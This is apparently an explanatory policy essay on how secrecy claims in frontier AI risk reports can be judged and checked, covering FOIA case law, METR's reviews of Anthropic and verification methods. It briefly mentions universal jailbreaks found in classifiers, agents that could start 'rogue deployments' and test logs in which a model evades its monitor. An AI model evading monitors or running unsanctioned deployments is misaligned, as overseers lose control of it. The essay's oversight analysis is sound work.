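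Whether to keep the list of trusted partners secret is harder to decide. The names would help an attacker who wanted a model that is good at hacking, and the organisations may not have agreed to be named. The government could still publish the number of partners and the criteria for choosing them.

### What a court can order

Federal judges decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and the agency has to justify its claim. A judge can demand a more detailed index, read the documents in private (which would take less than an hour for a seven-page framework), and order the agency to release all or part of a record. But judges give a lot of weight to officials' sworn statements about national security, so Exemption 1 may be the hardest claim to overcome, even though the August remark makes it look doubtful. News reports based on anonymous sources probably won't help the plaintiffs either,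 because courts generally do not treat a leak as an official disclosure.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) lists cases in which judges ordered agencies to process requests quickly, including one about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping under President George W. Bush. These are good precedents for a deadline, but they don't settle whether the government may keep this framework secret. If the group wins, the court could order the government to release the documents it requested, but could not use this lawsuit to rule that the review process is unlawful or make officials write clearer rules.

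Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported on the letter on 6 November, and none seems to have followed that month. Protect Democracy had asked for an answer by 30 September because the information would go out of date, but even the refusal came a month after that.

### What the testing institutes publish

Government testers can publish results without publishing their tests. In 2024 the UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, said it planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, but to publish selected results. That May it reported on five models without naming them. Later that year, it and its US counterpart published joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with scores for named models. In December 2025 the UK institute described trends across more than 30 models it had tested.

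In September 2025, the US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that year, published a detailed comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found DeepSeek's models less capable and easier to hijack. The center didn't need permission to test the models, because anyone could download them, and it had no confidential access to lose by criticising them. It was also free to publish the results, which suited the government's policy of promoting American AI.

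The new framework applies only to closed models, so testers will depend on developers' cooperation. The government has not said whether it will publish any results from the 30-day reviews.

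## How can a genuine security claim be told from a pretext?

If Protect Democracy's lawsuit reaches a ruling on the exemptions, a federal judge will have to decide whether the government has good reasons for withholding its AI framework. Courts, legislators and researchers have developed several tests for such claims, mostly in disputes over subjects such as food stamps, chemicals and explosives. Few of these tests bind an AI developer that redacts its own report, but any reader of the report can ask the same questions.

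### Does secrecy need a harm?

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they got from outside the government. The Act doesn't define "confidential", so in 1974 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, supplied a test in *National Parks v. Morton*. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, information was confidential if releasing it would either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it. An agency therefore had to predict what a rival would do with the information.

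In 1992 the same court made it easier for the government to withhold information that companies hand over voluntarily. The case, *Critical Mass v. NRC*, concerned the confidential reports of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety institute, which drew on candid comments from plant employees. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) reports that the court protected all commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. Such a rule is meant to keep people from withholding information because they fear publication. But the public also loses information. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 12 times in two years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued no public notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry in private.

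The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper reporter looking into food-stamp fraud had asked how much money each shop received from the programme. The lower courts ordered the government to release the figures because disclosure would not substantially harm the shops. The Supreme Court reversed, ruling that for the government to withhold information, its owner must customarily and actually keep it private. The court left open whether the government must also have promised to keep it private.

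This test is easy to apply, because a court can check who had access to a document, whether the owner marked it confidential and whether the same facts are already public. In one case a business lost its claim that its street address was secret because its own website listed it. But a court can't use the test to tell whether secrecy is justified. A developer embarrassed by a filter's 40 per cent success rate could keep that figure as private as a training method. Justice Stephen Breyer, who partly dissented, feared that the public would lose information for reasons "no better than convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

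The word "commercial" still limits the exemption. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) describes a dispute over the companies that supplied the federal government with a drug for executions. The Bureau of Prisons withheld their names, and a lower court agreed because bad publicity could lose them business. The D.C. Circuit (2023) reversed that ruling because the Bureau had not given a detailed and specific explanation. According to Varadarajan, the court held that information must be commercial in itself, and that it does not become commercial because public criticism would affect a company's business.

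That ruling could matter to the AI framework, because the government withheld the names of "trusted partners" under the same exemption. In 2015 a lower court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could affect them commercially. Since 2023 that argument has not been enough in Washington's federal courts. The government may still win, because a developer's customer list is more plainly commercial.

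Safety records may or may not count as commercial. One court ruled in 2021 that a company's internal analysis of misconduct and its training materials for compliance staff were not commercial. Other courts have protected accounts of how firms carried out their compliance programmes. A court could rule either way on a frontier developer's record of how its staff handled a security alert.

The D.C. Circuit's definition of a trade secret under the Act is more useful for AI, because it covers how a company makes a product but generally not how the product performs. In 2001 the court refused to treat the features and performance of airbags as trade secrets. On that reasoning, a method of training a monitor could be a trade secret, but the number of attacks the monitor missed could not. That number might still count as confidential commercial information, and a state court applying California's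 AI law could define trade secrets more broadly.

A regulator can also prevent some disputes. Several courts have held that information is not confidential if the agency told companies in advance that it would publish it. An AI regulator that wanted to publish failure rates could therefore say so when it asked companies for them.

### "Would", not "could"

Since 2016, an agency with a valid exemption must usually also show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure. The D.C. Circuit (2021) applied this requirement strictly when news organisations asked for records about FBI agents who posed as journalists. The agency had to explain how releasing a particular kind of record would, and not merely could, damage the interest that the exemption protects. Fear of embarrassment was not enough.

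The FBI had offered two general paragraphs about how disclosure would make its staff less candid. The court found them hardly different from a declaration the bureau had filed in another case in 2008, before the requirement existed. It rejected the bureau's argument for withholding draft slides and a list of factual corrections. But it accepted the argument for withholding emails in which officials debated a new policy, because they might have written those differently if they had expected the public to read them.

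Anyone can use the court's comparison. A stated reason that would fit any document equally well is not evidence about a particular one. Anthropic gave the Transparency Index the same sentence for 27 indicators, and gave a UK committee a single explanation for all the redactions in METR's report. Those explanations may be true, but they don't help a reader tell a well-justified redaction from a poorly justified one.

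Courts disagree about what the requirement means for business secrets. In 2022, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, looked for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A federal court in California decided in 2019 that the loss of privacy is itself the harm. Because every disclosure ends privacy, that reading makes the requirement almost meaningless.

Even under the stricter version, Exemption 4 gives no weight to how badly the public needs the information. In August 2026 a federal court let the US Department of Agriculture withhold parts of two documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for climate-friendly beef labels. According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), one document set out an accounting method, and the court found that disclosure would foreseeably cause competitive harm.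 A rival could well use such a method, but a shopper would also need it to check the label.

### A real danger and the wrong exemption

Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, asked the Navy for maps and data showing how far apart it had to keep the explosives stored at a base there and how far a blast might reach. The Navy refused, saying that disclosure would threaten the security of the base and the surrounding community, according to the Department of Justice's guidance on the case. As with the chemical plants' worst-case scenarios, the people who wanted the information were among those in danger.

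The Navy relied on Exemption 2, which covers an agency's internal personnel rules. Over three decades, courts had stretched it to cover almost any internal record that might help someone break the law. Milner told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that this reading was so broad that "it would almost be impossible to argue against". The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) sided with Milner, finding that the reading had no basis in the text and limiting the exemption to records about employee relations and human resources.

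The court acknowledged that the security concern was serious, and it did not find that the Navy was lying. It asked whether Congress had allowed secrecy for this reason, and told the government to use another exemption or ask Congress for a new one. Congress soon gave the Defense Department an exemption for sensitive information about critical infrastructure, including explosives. Officials who use it must weigh the public's interest in disclosure.

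An outsider can check the reason for a redaction against the text of the law without seeing the secret. California's redaction clause does not mention embarrassment or lawsuits, so a redaction made only for those reasons fails this test whatever the document contains. But a truly dangerous fact can fall outside every listed ground, and a company that knows the list can fit its reasons to it.

### The accident report in the Reynolds case

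In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without reading the report.

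The justices set out a test that American courts still use for state secrets. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then asks whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but a judge who is convinced of the danger should not insist on seeing the document. The widows' need seemed limited because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify.

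The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It revealed that the Air Force had failed to make changes to the plane meant to prevent engine fires, which was what the widows had needed to prove. The report did not describe how the secret equipment worked.

The case falls short of proving a pretext, though many people have treated it as proof ever since. When the families went back to court, a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force had not committed fraud, because its claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment. In the early 1950s, details of a bomber still in service might have interested the Soviet Union. Even so, nobody had checked whether the Air Force could give the widows the passage about the missing changes and withhold the rest, though a judge could have done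 so in an afternoon by reading the report in private.

### Rules against hiding mistakes

US officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The Senate bill drafted after the Bayer hearings used much the same language. Under the current executive order on classification, issued in 2009, the official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security.

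The ban on classifying information "in order to" prevent embarrassment is hard to enforce because it depends on motive, and officials seldom write down a bad one. Courts have generally accepted that information can be both embarrassing and properly classified. The ban works best as a warning to honest officials, and it also gives staff with access to the material grounds to challenge its classification.

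The 2013 Tshwane Principles on national security secrecy, which 22 organisations drafted after consulting more than 500 experts, partly solve this problem. They require a government to show a real and identifiable risk of significant harm, to weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure, and to use the least restrictive means of preventing it. A security interest does not count as legitimate if its real purpose *or primary impact* is to protect something else, such as officials' reputations.

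Because the principles refer to impact, a reviewer can reject secrecy without establishing the motive for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not seem to have wanted to hide the Erwin spill, but the main effect of withholding its enforcement order was to keep neighbours from using their right to a hearing. The principles are not binding, though, and deciding which of two effects is "primary" can be as hard as deciding which of two motives is.

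### Making the company give its reasons first

The US law on toxic substances requires companies to justify their claims of confidentiality. Under the version in force until 2016, they could mark information as confidential without explaining why in advance. Congressional auditors reported in 2005 that about 95 per cent of notices about new chemicals contained some information marked that way. When confidentiality is this easy to claim, the claim is very weak evidence that the information needs protection.

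Congress changed this in 2016. A company must now state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires its disclosure, that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that nobody could readily discover it by taking the product apart. It must usually give supporting reasons when it submits the information. The Environmental Protection Agency must review most claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. Protection generally lapses after ten years unless the company justifies it again.

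The law also excludes most health and safety studies from secrecy protection, though companies may still withhold parts that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Applied to AI, this approach would make the results of dangerous-capability tests public by default and protect the training methods. It would need an extra exception for test questions that could themselves help someone build a weapon. It would also need a regulator with enough staff to read the secrecy claims, which California has not provided.

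Cofone and Strandburg propose another way to shift the burden. A company can publish its error rates first, since these generally reveal neither a trade secret nor a way to cheat. If the errors are numerous or fall in a suspicious pattern, regulators would presume that further disclosure is necessary unless the company showed otherwise. The proposal would work well for a monitor that missed 18 of 120 staged thefts. It suits AI catastrophes less well, because nobody can collect an error rate for an event that has not happened.

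### What would an attacker gain?

After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies took many maps off their websites. In 2004, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, examined how much difference this made to an attacker. Its researchers asked whether each dataset would help someone choose a target or plan an attack, and whether that person could easily get the same information elsewhere. They also wanted agencies to weigh the benefits of keeping the data public.

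The researchers found 629 publicly available federal datasets with geographic information. Fewer than 6 per cent looked useful to an attacker, at most six datasets (fewer than 1 per cent) were both useful and unique, and none seemed critical. Attackers could often learn more by visiting the site or reading a textbook, and if they lacked information about one target, they could choose another.

These counts are good evidence that officials' first guesses about danger tend to be too broad, but they do not carry over to frontier AI. Outsiders cannot observe an unreleased model directly, so a developer's internal information will more often be unique. To justify withholding it, the information must also be useful to an attacker. For example, outsiders may not know what share of a company's research AI has sped up, but knowing it may not help a thief. Examining datasets one at a time also does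 little to answer the mosaic argument.

### METR's four criteria

The most relevant test was written for a frontier developer's own report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, it judged the redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information is missing, and how much of it?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reasons given in public?
- **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
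- **Materiality:** do the cuts bear on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

Materiality is the most valuable addition, because none of the court tests depends on whether a reader can still follow the argument. But METR defined it rather narrowly. Read literally, the definition would exclude a redaction that hid the main support for a claim METR agreed with. In practice METR went further and identified the comparisons between models as material to its assessment, although it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

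Anthropic had asked METR to use these criteria, so the company chose both the reviewer and the questions. The criteria don't cover whether a redaction should expire or whether anyone besides the reviewer should see the redacted text. Those omissions mattered little for small cuts in a pilot report, but they matter more when a parliamentary committee wants the missing evidence.

### Eight questions to ask of a redaction

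Each of these tests catches something that the others miss. Together they suggest eight questions:

1. **What harm would disclosure do?** "Security" names a subject. "A thief would know which server to attack" names a harm.
2. **Who would do it?** A reason that applies to a rival may not apply to a regulator.
3. **By what steps?** Each step should be likely, and the missing text should make at least one of them easier.
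4. **Is the information already known?** If not, could the attacker easily find it or do without it?
5. **Would a narrower cut prevent the same harm?**
6. **When does the secrecy end?** A date is best, but an event such as a completed repair will do.
7. **Has the holder offered the text in confidence to someone able to judge it?**
8. **Does the missing part embarrass the holder?**

The questions about harm should come first, because good behaviour can't justify withholding harmless information. An outsider can often answer the questions about expiry and confidential access without seeing the withheld text, but usually only someone who has read it can judge whether a smaller redaction would be enough.

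Embarrassment needs careful handling. Suppose that one redaction in ten is a pretext, that 90 per cent of pretexts hide something embarrassing, and that 20 per cent of sound redactions happen to do so as well. These figures are invented. The chance that an embarrassing redaction is a pretext is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

Learning that a redacted passage is embarrassing raises the probability that the redaction is a pretext from 10 to 33 per cent, but two out of three such redactions are still sound. The embarrassment is therefore a good reason to have someone read the text before deciding whether to publish it.

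### The questions applied to three cases

| Question | Cryptographic weaknesses | Bayer's accident | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Exposed communications | An attack on the plant | Faster, riskier AI development |
| By whom? | Spies and criminals | Terrorists | Rival developers |
| By what steps? | Few and direct | Plausible for a site map, none for poor staff training | Several, each uncertain |
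| Already known? | Apparently not | In part | Only the main conclusions |
| Would a narrower cut do? | Hard to tell | Yes | Probably, for some items |
| When does it end? | No date, but mostly once users have moved | No date | No date |
| Offered in confidence? | The US government knew first | Critical facts kept from emergency responders | METR read it, and a UK committee has asked to |
| Embarrassing? | No | Yes, as the company admitted | Not obviously |

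Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to withhold their cryptographic methods does well on nearly every question. The main doubt is whether they could have published a little more, such as a list of the kinds of systems affected. That might have calmed the rumours, but it might also have pointed attackers to the algorithm, and only someone who knows the weaknesses can judge whether it would have.

Bayer's claim fails because it was too broad. A detailed plan of the site could have helped an attacker, and the company could have asked the Chemical Safety Board to leave it out of the presentation. Instead, it tried to restrict an account of why two workers had died. Asking the questions would have exposed this before the chief executive's admission, because publishing the workers' lack of training could not plausibly have led to a terrorist attack.

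The redactions in METR's assessment are the hardest of the three to judge. Anthropic named a harm and the people who would cause it, and there is little sign of pretext. But its stated reason was that the information *could* accelerate other developers, and the D.C. Circuit refused to accept that kind of wording from the FBI. Anthropic could set a date for reviewing the redactions, because details of this autumn's research will be worth less to a competitor in a year or two.

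If Anthropic agrees to the UK committee's request for a confidential copy, that will be further evidence for its claim that it is worried about rivals.

### When the questions give no answer

Some security claims, such as that speeding up a rival is dangerous, depend on forecasts that reasonable people dispute. Someone who expects AI progress to be safe will regard METR's missing evidence as only a trade secret, while someone who expects a disaster may think Anthropic published too much. Answering the eight questions can make them state where they disagree, but it can't settle which of them is right.

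Very large but unlikely harms are also difficult to assess. A one-in-a-million chance of helping someone start a pandemic could outweigh a substantial public benefit, but nobody can measure a probability that small. A developer can therefore defend almost any redaction by describing a bad enough outcome. It helps to ask the developer how someone would use the redacted text to cause harm, because those steps are easier to examine than a probability. This helps less if describing the steps would itself be dangerous, in which case the developer has to show them to someone in private.

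The answers can also conflict. Suppose a test report shows that a company ignored three warnings about a flaw in its monitor that still exists. Publishing the whole account would help an attacker and cause a scandal for the company, which probably wants to avoid both.

A security risk can be real even when the company also has a selfish reason for secrecy. Bayer's site plan was just as useful to an attacker after the company admitted that it also wanted to avoid bad publicity. A rule that cancelled every redaction made partly for selfish reasons would sometimes put the public at risk, and it would give executives a reason to hide those motives. In the monitor example, the company should keep the flaw secret until it has fixed it, but disclose now that it received three warnings and did not act on them.

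## How can outsiders check information that is not published?

People who cannot read a withheld passage rely on the account of someone who has read it, or on a technical method that confirms a fact about it without revealing it. Frontier developers already use some of these methods, while others come from arms control and cryptography.

### A summary for the public, details for the regulator

Under tiered disclosure, a company gives each audience a different amount of detail about the same fact. Charnock and colleagues describe how this could work for the computing power a company devotes to its internal models. The public could learn what share of the company's internal computing those models use, while a regulator, or an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement, could get the number of chip-hours. They also suggest that companies report test scores after each major update to an internal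 model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

Companies can let skilled outsiders examine what they do not publish. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a filter on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

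Unless someone compares the public version with the confidential one, the two can come to differ without anyone noticing. METR made this comparison for Anthropic's August statement about its research speed. The EU's AI Office can do the same for developers that signed the Code of Practice, but no official in California or New York can do so routinely.

The public also has to trust the officials who read the details. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not mean anyone has altered a test result, but people who can't see the results have little reason to trust them except the testers' independence.

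### Confidential copies for legislators

Legislators decide whether the rules are good enough, so they have a strong claim to see the withheld evidence. If members of rival parties read it and publicly agreed that it supported the published conclusion, outsiders would have some reason to trust that conclusion. Few legislators could judge technical evidence alone, but a committee can appoint a specialist adviser to read it with them.

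Companies have some reason to worry that legislators would publish the documents. In 2018 a House of Commons committee investigating Facebook used its powers to make a visiting American software executive hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. It then published about 250 pages of them. The committee had not promised Facebook confidentiality, but the case shows that MPs can publish a company's secrets when they think the public interest requires it.

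Byrne's committee wants METR's full assessment, but British parliamentary committees have little power to force disclosure. They can order people in Britain to produce papers, but the House of Commons last fined anyone in 1666. The US Congress has more power because it can ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

### Reading under supervision

A developer can let people read its material under supervision, as the US government did with the chemical scenarios. OpenAI agreed to this in 2024, when authors were suing it over its training data. Their lawyers and experts could inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not bring recording devices.

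Supervised reading is less reliable if the company runs the reading room. In a separate lawsuit that year, lawyers for *The New York Times* searched OpenAI's training data on machines that the company supplied. OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the search results, and the lawyers had to redo part of their work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. A company that supplies the machines may also be able to see what visitors search for.

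Governments have used reading rooms for legislators too. In 2016, members of the German parliament could read draft texts of a trade agreement between the EU and the US in a guarded room for two hours at a time, but could not discuss the contents in public. In May of that year, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the texts. Its source never became public, so it is not known whether the leak came from a reading room.

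A risk report suits this kind of reading better than a huge dataset because an expert can read the report in a day or two. What the public learns depends mostly on what readers are allowed to say afterwards. A reader who is allowed to state a conclusion and describe the kind of evidence behind it is much more useful than one who may only confirm that they took part.

### Evaluators inside the company

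Someone who reads a company's report sees only what the company chose to write down. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR also got existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, but it still had to know what to ask for. An evaluator who works inside the company can look for information without first knowing what to request.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and share evidence and conclusions about the risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access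 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the banks they oversee. The AI version is weaker than this comparison suggests, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

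METR has some protection against financial pressure because it is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though it accepts free model access and computing credits from several developers. Anthropic is paying another embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty. Some critics worry about independence for a different reason. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator with those ties could be too friendly with the staff of safety-minded companies, too quick to see catastrophic risks, or both.

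The value of deep access to a model depends on the question an auditor is trying to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal activity each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model.
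- To detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input, seeing inside was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, seeing one layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit.

The first two experiments used small models built for the tests, so the results may not apply to frontier systems. But they suggest that an evaluator who is refused deep access could sometimes ask for more queries instead, and that deep access matters most when the company might cheat.

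Outside investigators may get only limited access even on the company's premises. Goyal and colleagues point out that in the only outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### Can evaluators keep secrets?

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns in its policy that if staff deny having access to a model whenever they don't have it, people can interpret a refusal to answer as a yes. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock conversations.

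The evaluator METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information, but it called both near misses and spent more on security. Thieves could get several developers' information by breaching one evaluator that works with them all, or a regulator that collects all their files.

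Confidentiality also limits what evaluators tell the public. METR's policy is that staff should base their comments about developers on public information, and avoid blanket statements such as "no company's model can do this task", except in official communications. So a researcher who knows from confidential work that a company's public claim is misleading can't simply tell a journalist.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

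METR's multi-company pilot in early 2026 gave developers less control than most earlier arrangements. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public version, but none could veto that version. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

The public learned that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to stop.

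METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. It set a high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided comparing companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider especially relevant. Before approving the release of its information, any company could also have left without anyone telling the public. Four companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had left after seeing its results.

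Other agreements were stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may still leave out a harsh sentence to avoid an argument.

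In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

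The companies disputed parts of this, and Stan (2026) summarised their replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers about large cuts.

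The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed much of the story in its reply. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it. The veto over METR's October review is hard to reconcile with the claim that established evaluators decide what to publish, although that review began under older terms.

Anthropic seems to have changed its position during the talks. According to Stan, the sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Under the terms it announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them, even if METR disagrees. An arbitrator with access to the text could settle such disputes without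 publishing it.

Reuters also reported two proposed safeguards against leaks. Under one, company employees would watch the evaluators at work, which would discourage staff from telling the evaluators anything awkward. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This rule is easier to defend, but it would make companies harder to compare and require more experts, who are scarce.

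The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described a letter from outside experts, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that listed conditions the companies should accept before letting evaluators in. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

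### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR now opens its reviews with a redaction statement. Under its October terms with Anthropic, METR may tell readers whether the company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. On 5 November, METR warned readers in one statement how much evidence was missing from its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and reassured them in another about its review of the August report.

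Readers can see from these statements how much a conclusion depends on trusting METR. Without the statements, readers would assume that the conclusion rested entirely on the published evidence, and would judge it too weak or too strong.

A reader who distrusts METR's judgement can't use METR's redaction statement to reach a different conclusion, because it does not reveal what the hidden evidence shows. METR also decides which redactions are important enough to mention, and in the spring pilot it did not individually flag some interesting supporting details that companies removed. A redaction statement also can't cover evidence that the company never showed the evaluator.

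Cotra (2026), who had run METR's multi-company pilot, raised a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for verdicts based on private judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on existing tests. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants have agreed on the rules, but AI researchers still have to develop such rules and need to argue over the evidence to do so. This is a good reason to publish more evidence, though it does not show that any particular secret is safe to publish.

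### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections of sites that hold legitimate secrets. One member country can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another, and the host must let the inspectors in. The host may use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting sample analysis to a search for banned chemicals. It can also have inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter, instead of opening them all.

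A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. California's redaction clause contains no such duty. If it did, a developer that redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress would have to offer other evidence of how fast its research was moving.

Random selection would suit the logs of AI tests. Suppose that a company has 1,000 logs and that 5 per cent of them show a model evading its monitor. If an inspector opens 60 logs at random, the chance of missing every bad one is about

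0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The inspector would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad log while reading only 6 per cent of the logs. If only one log were bad, the chance would be 6 per cent. The company would also have to prove that the 1,000 logs were complete.

No country demanded one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so its strongest tool has hardly been tested. Demanding one amounts to a public accusation. An AI regulator might be just as reluctant to use a power it kept for emergencies, a problem that routine inspections avoid.

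*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan that goes much further, an arms-control agreement between the US and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the agreement, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, and the two governments could agree to ban research that worried them. The argument that disclosure speeds up rivals would then be much weaker, because rivals would already have the research. But no such agreement exists, and a company that opened its files without one would give away its lead.

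### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors who want to confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads have a harder problem, because even a simple measurement can reveal a weapon's design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead and count how many reached each of a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host country would secretly load each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

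| Detector | Loaded in advance | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 250 | 950 |
| B | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 480 | 1,030 |

If the warhead is real, every detector reads 1,000 and the inspectors learn nothing about its design. The host could load the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one they already accept as real. Physicists tested the idea on simple metal objects in 2016, but no treaty has used it to verify that a country is dismantling its warheads.

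A sealed computer could do something similar for AI. A government laboratory has test questions about pathogens that it does not want to show a company, and the company has a model it does not want to hand over. Both could go into a machine that releases only the score. Some chips already encrypt data while they process it and produce a signed record of the program they ran, usually with only a small loss of speed. But the company would probably own the machine, and in 2025 researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from chips of this kind, so the testers would have to guard the hardware. They would also need evidence that the model in the machine was the one the company used, just as weapons inspectors need one warhead they know to be real.

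### Committing to a document now and revealing it later

A company that publishes the hash of a secret document today can prove later that it has not changed the document. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash.

The invented company whose monitor missed 18 of 120 staged thefts saves a file containing only the characters "18". A common method called SHA-256 turns the file into 64 characters beginning with 4ec9599f, which the company publishes. A year later it reveals the file, and anyone can run SHA-256 on it and get the same 64 characters. If the company claimed the file had contained "12", readers would get characters beginning with 6b51d431 and know it was lying.

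In this version, a rival could calculate the hash of every number from 0 to 120 and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company should add a long random code to the file before hashing it, and reveal that code along with the number.

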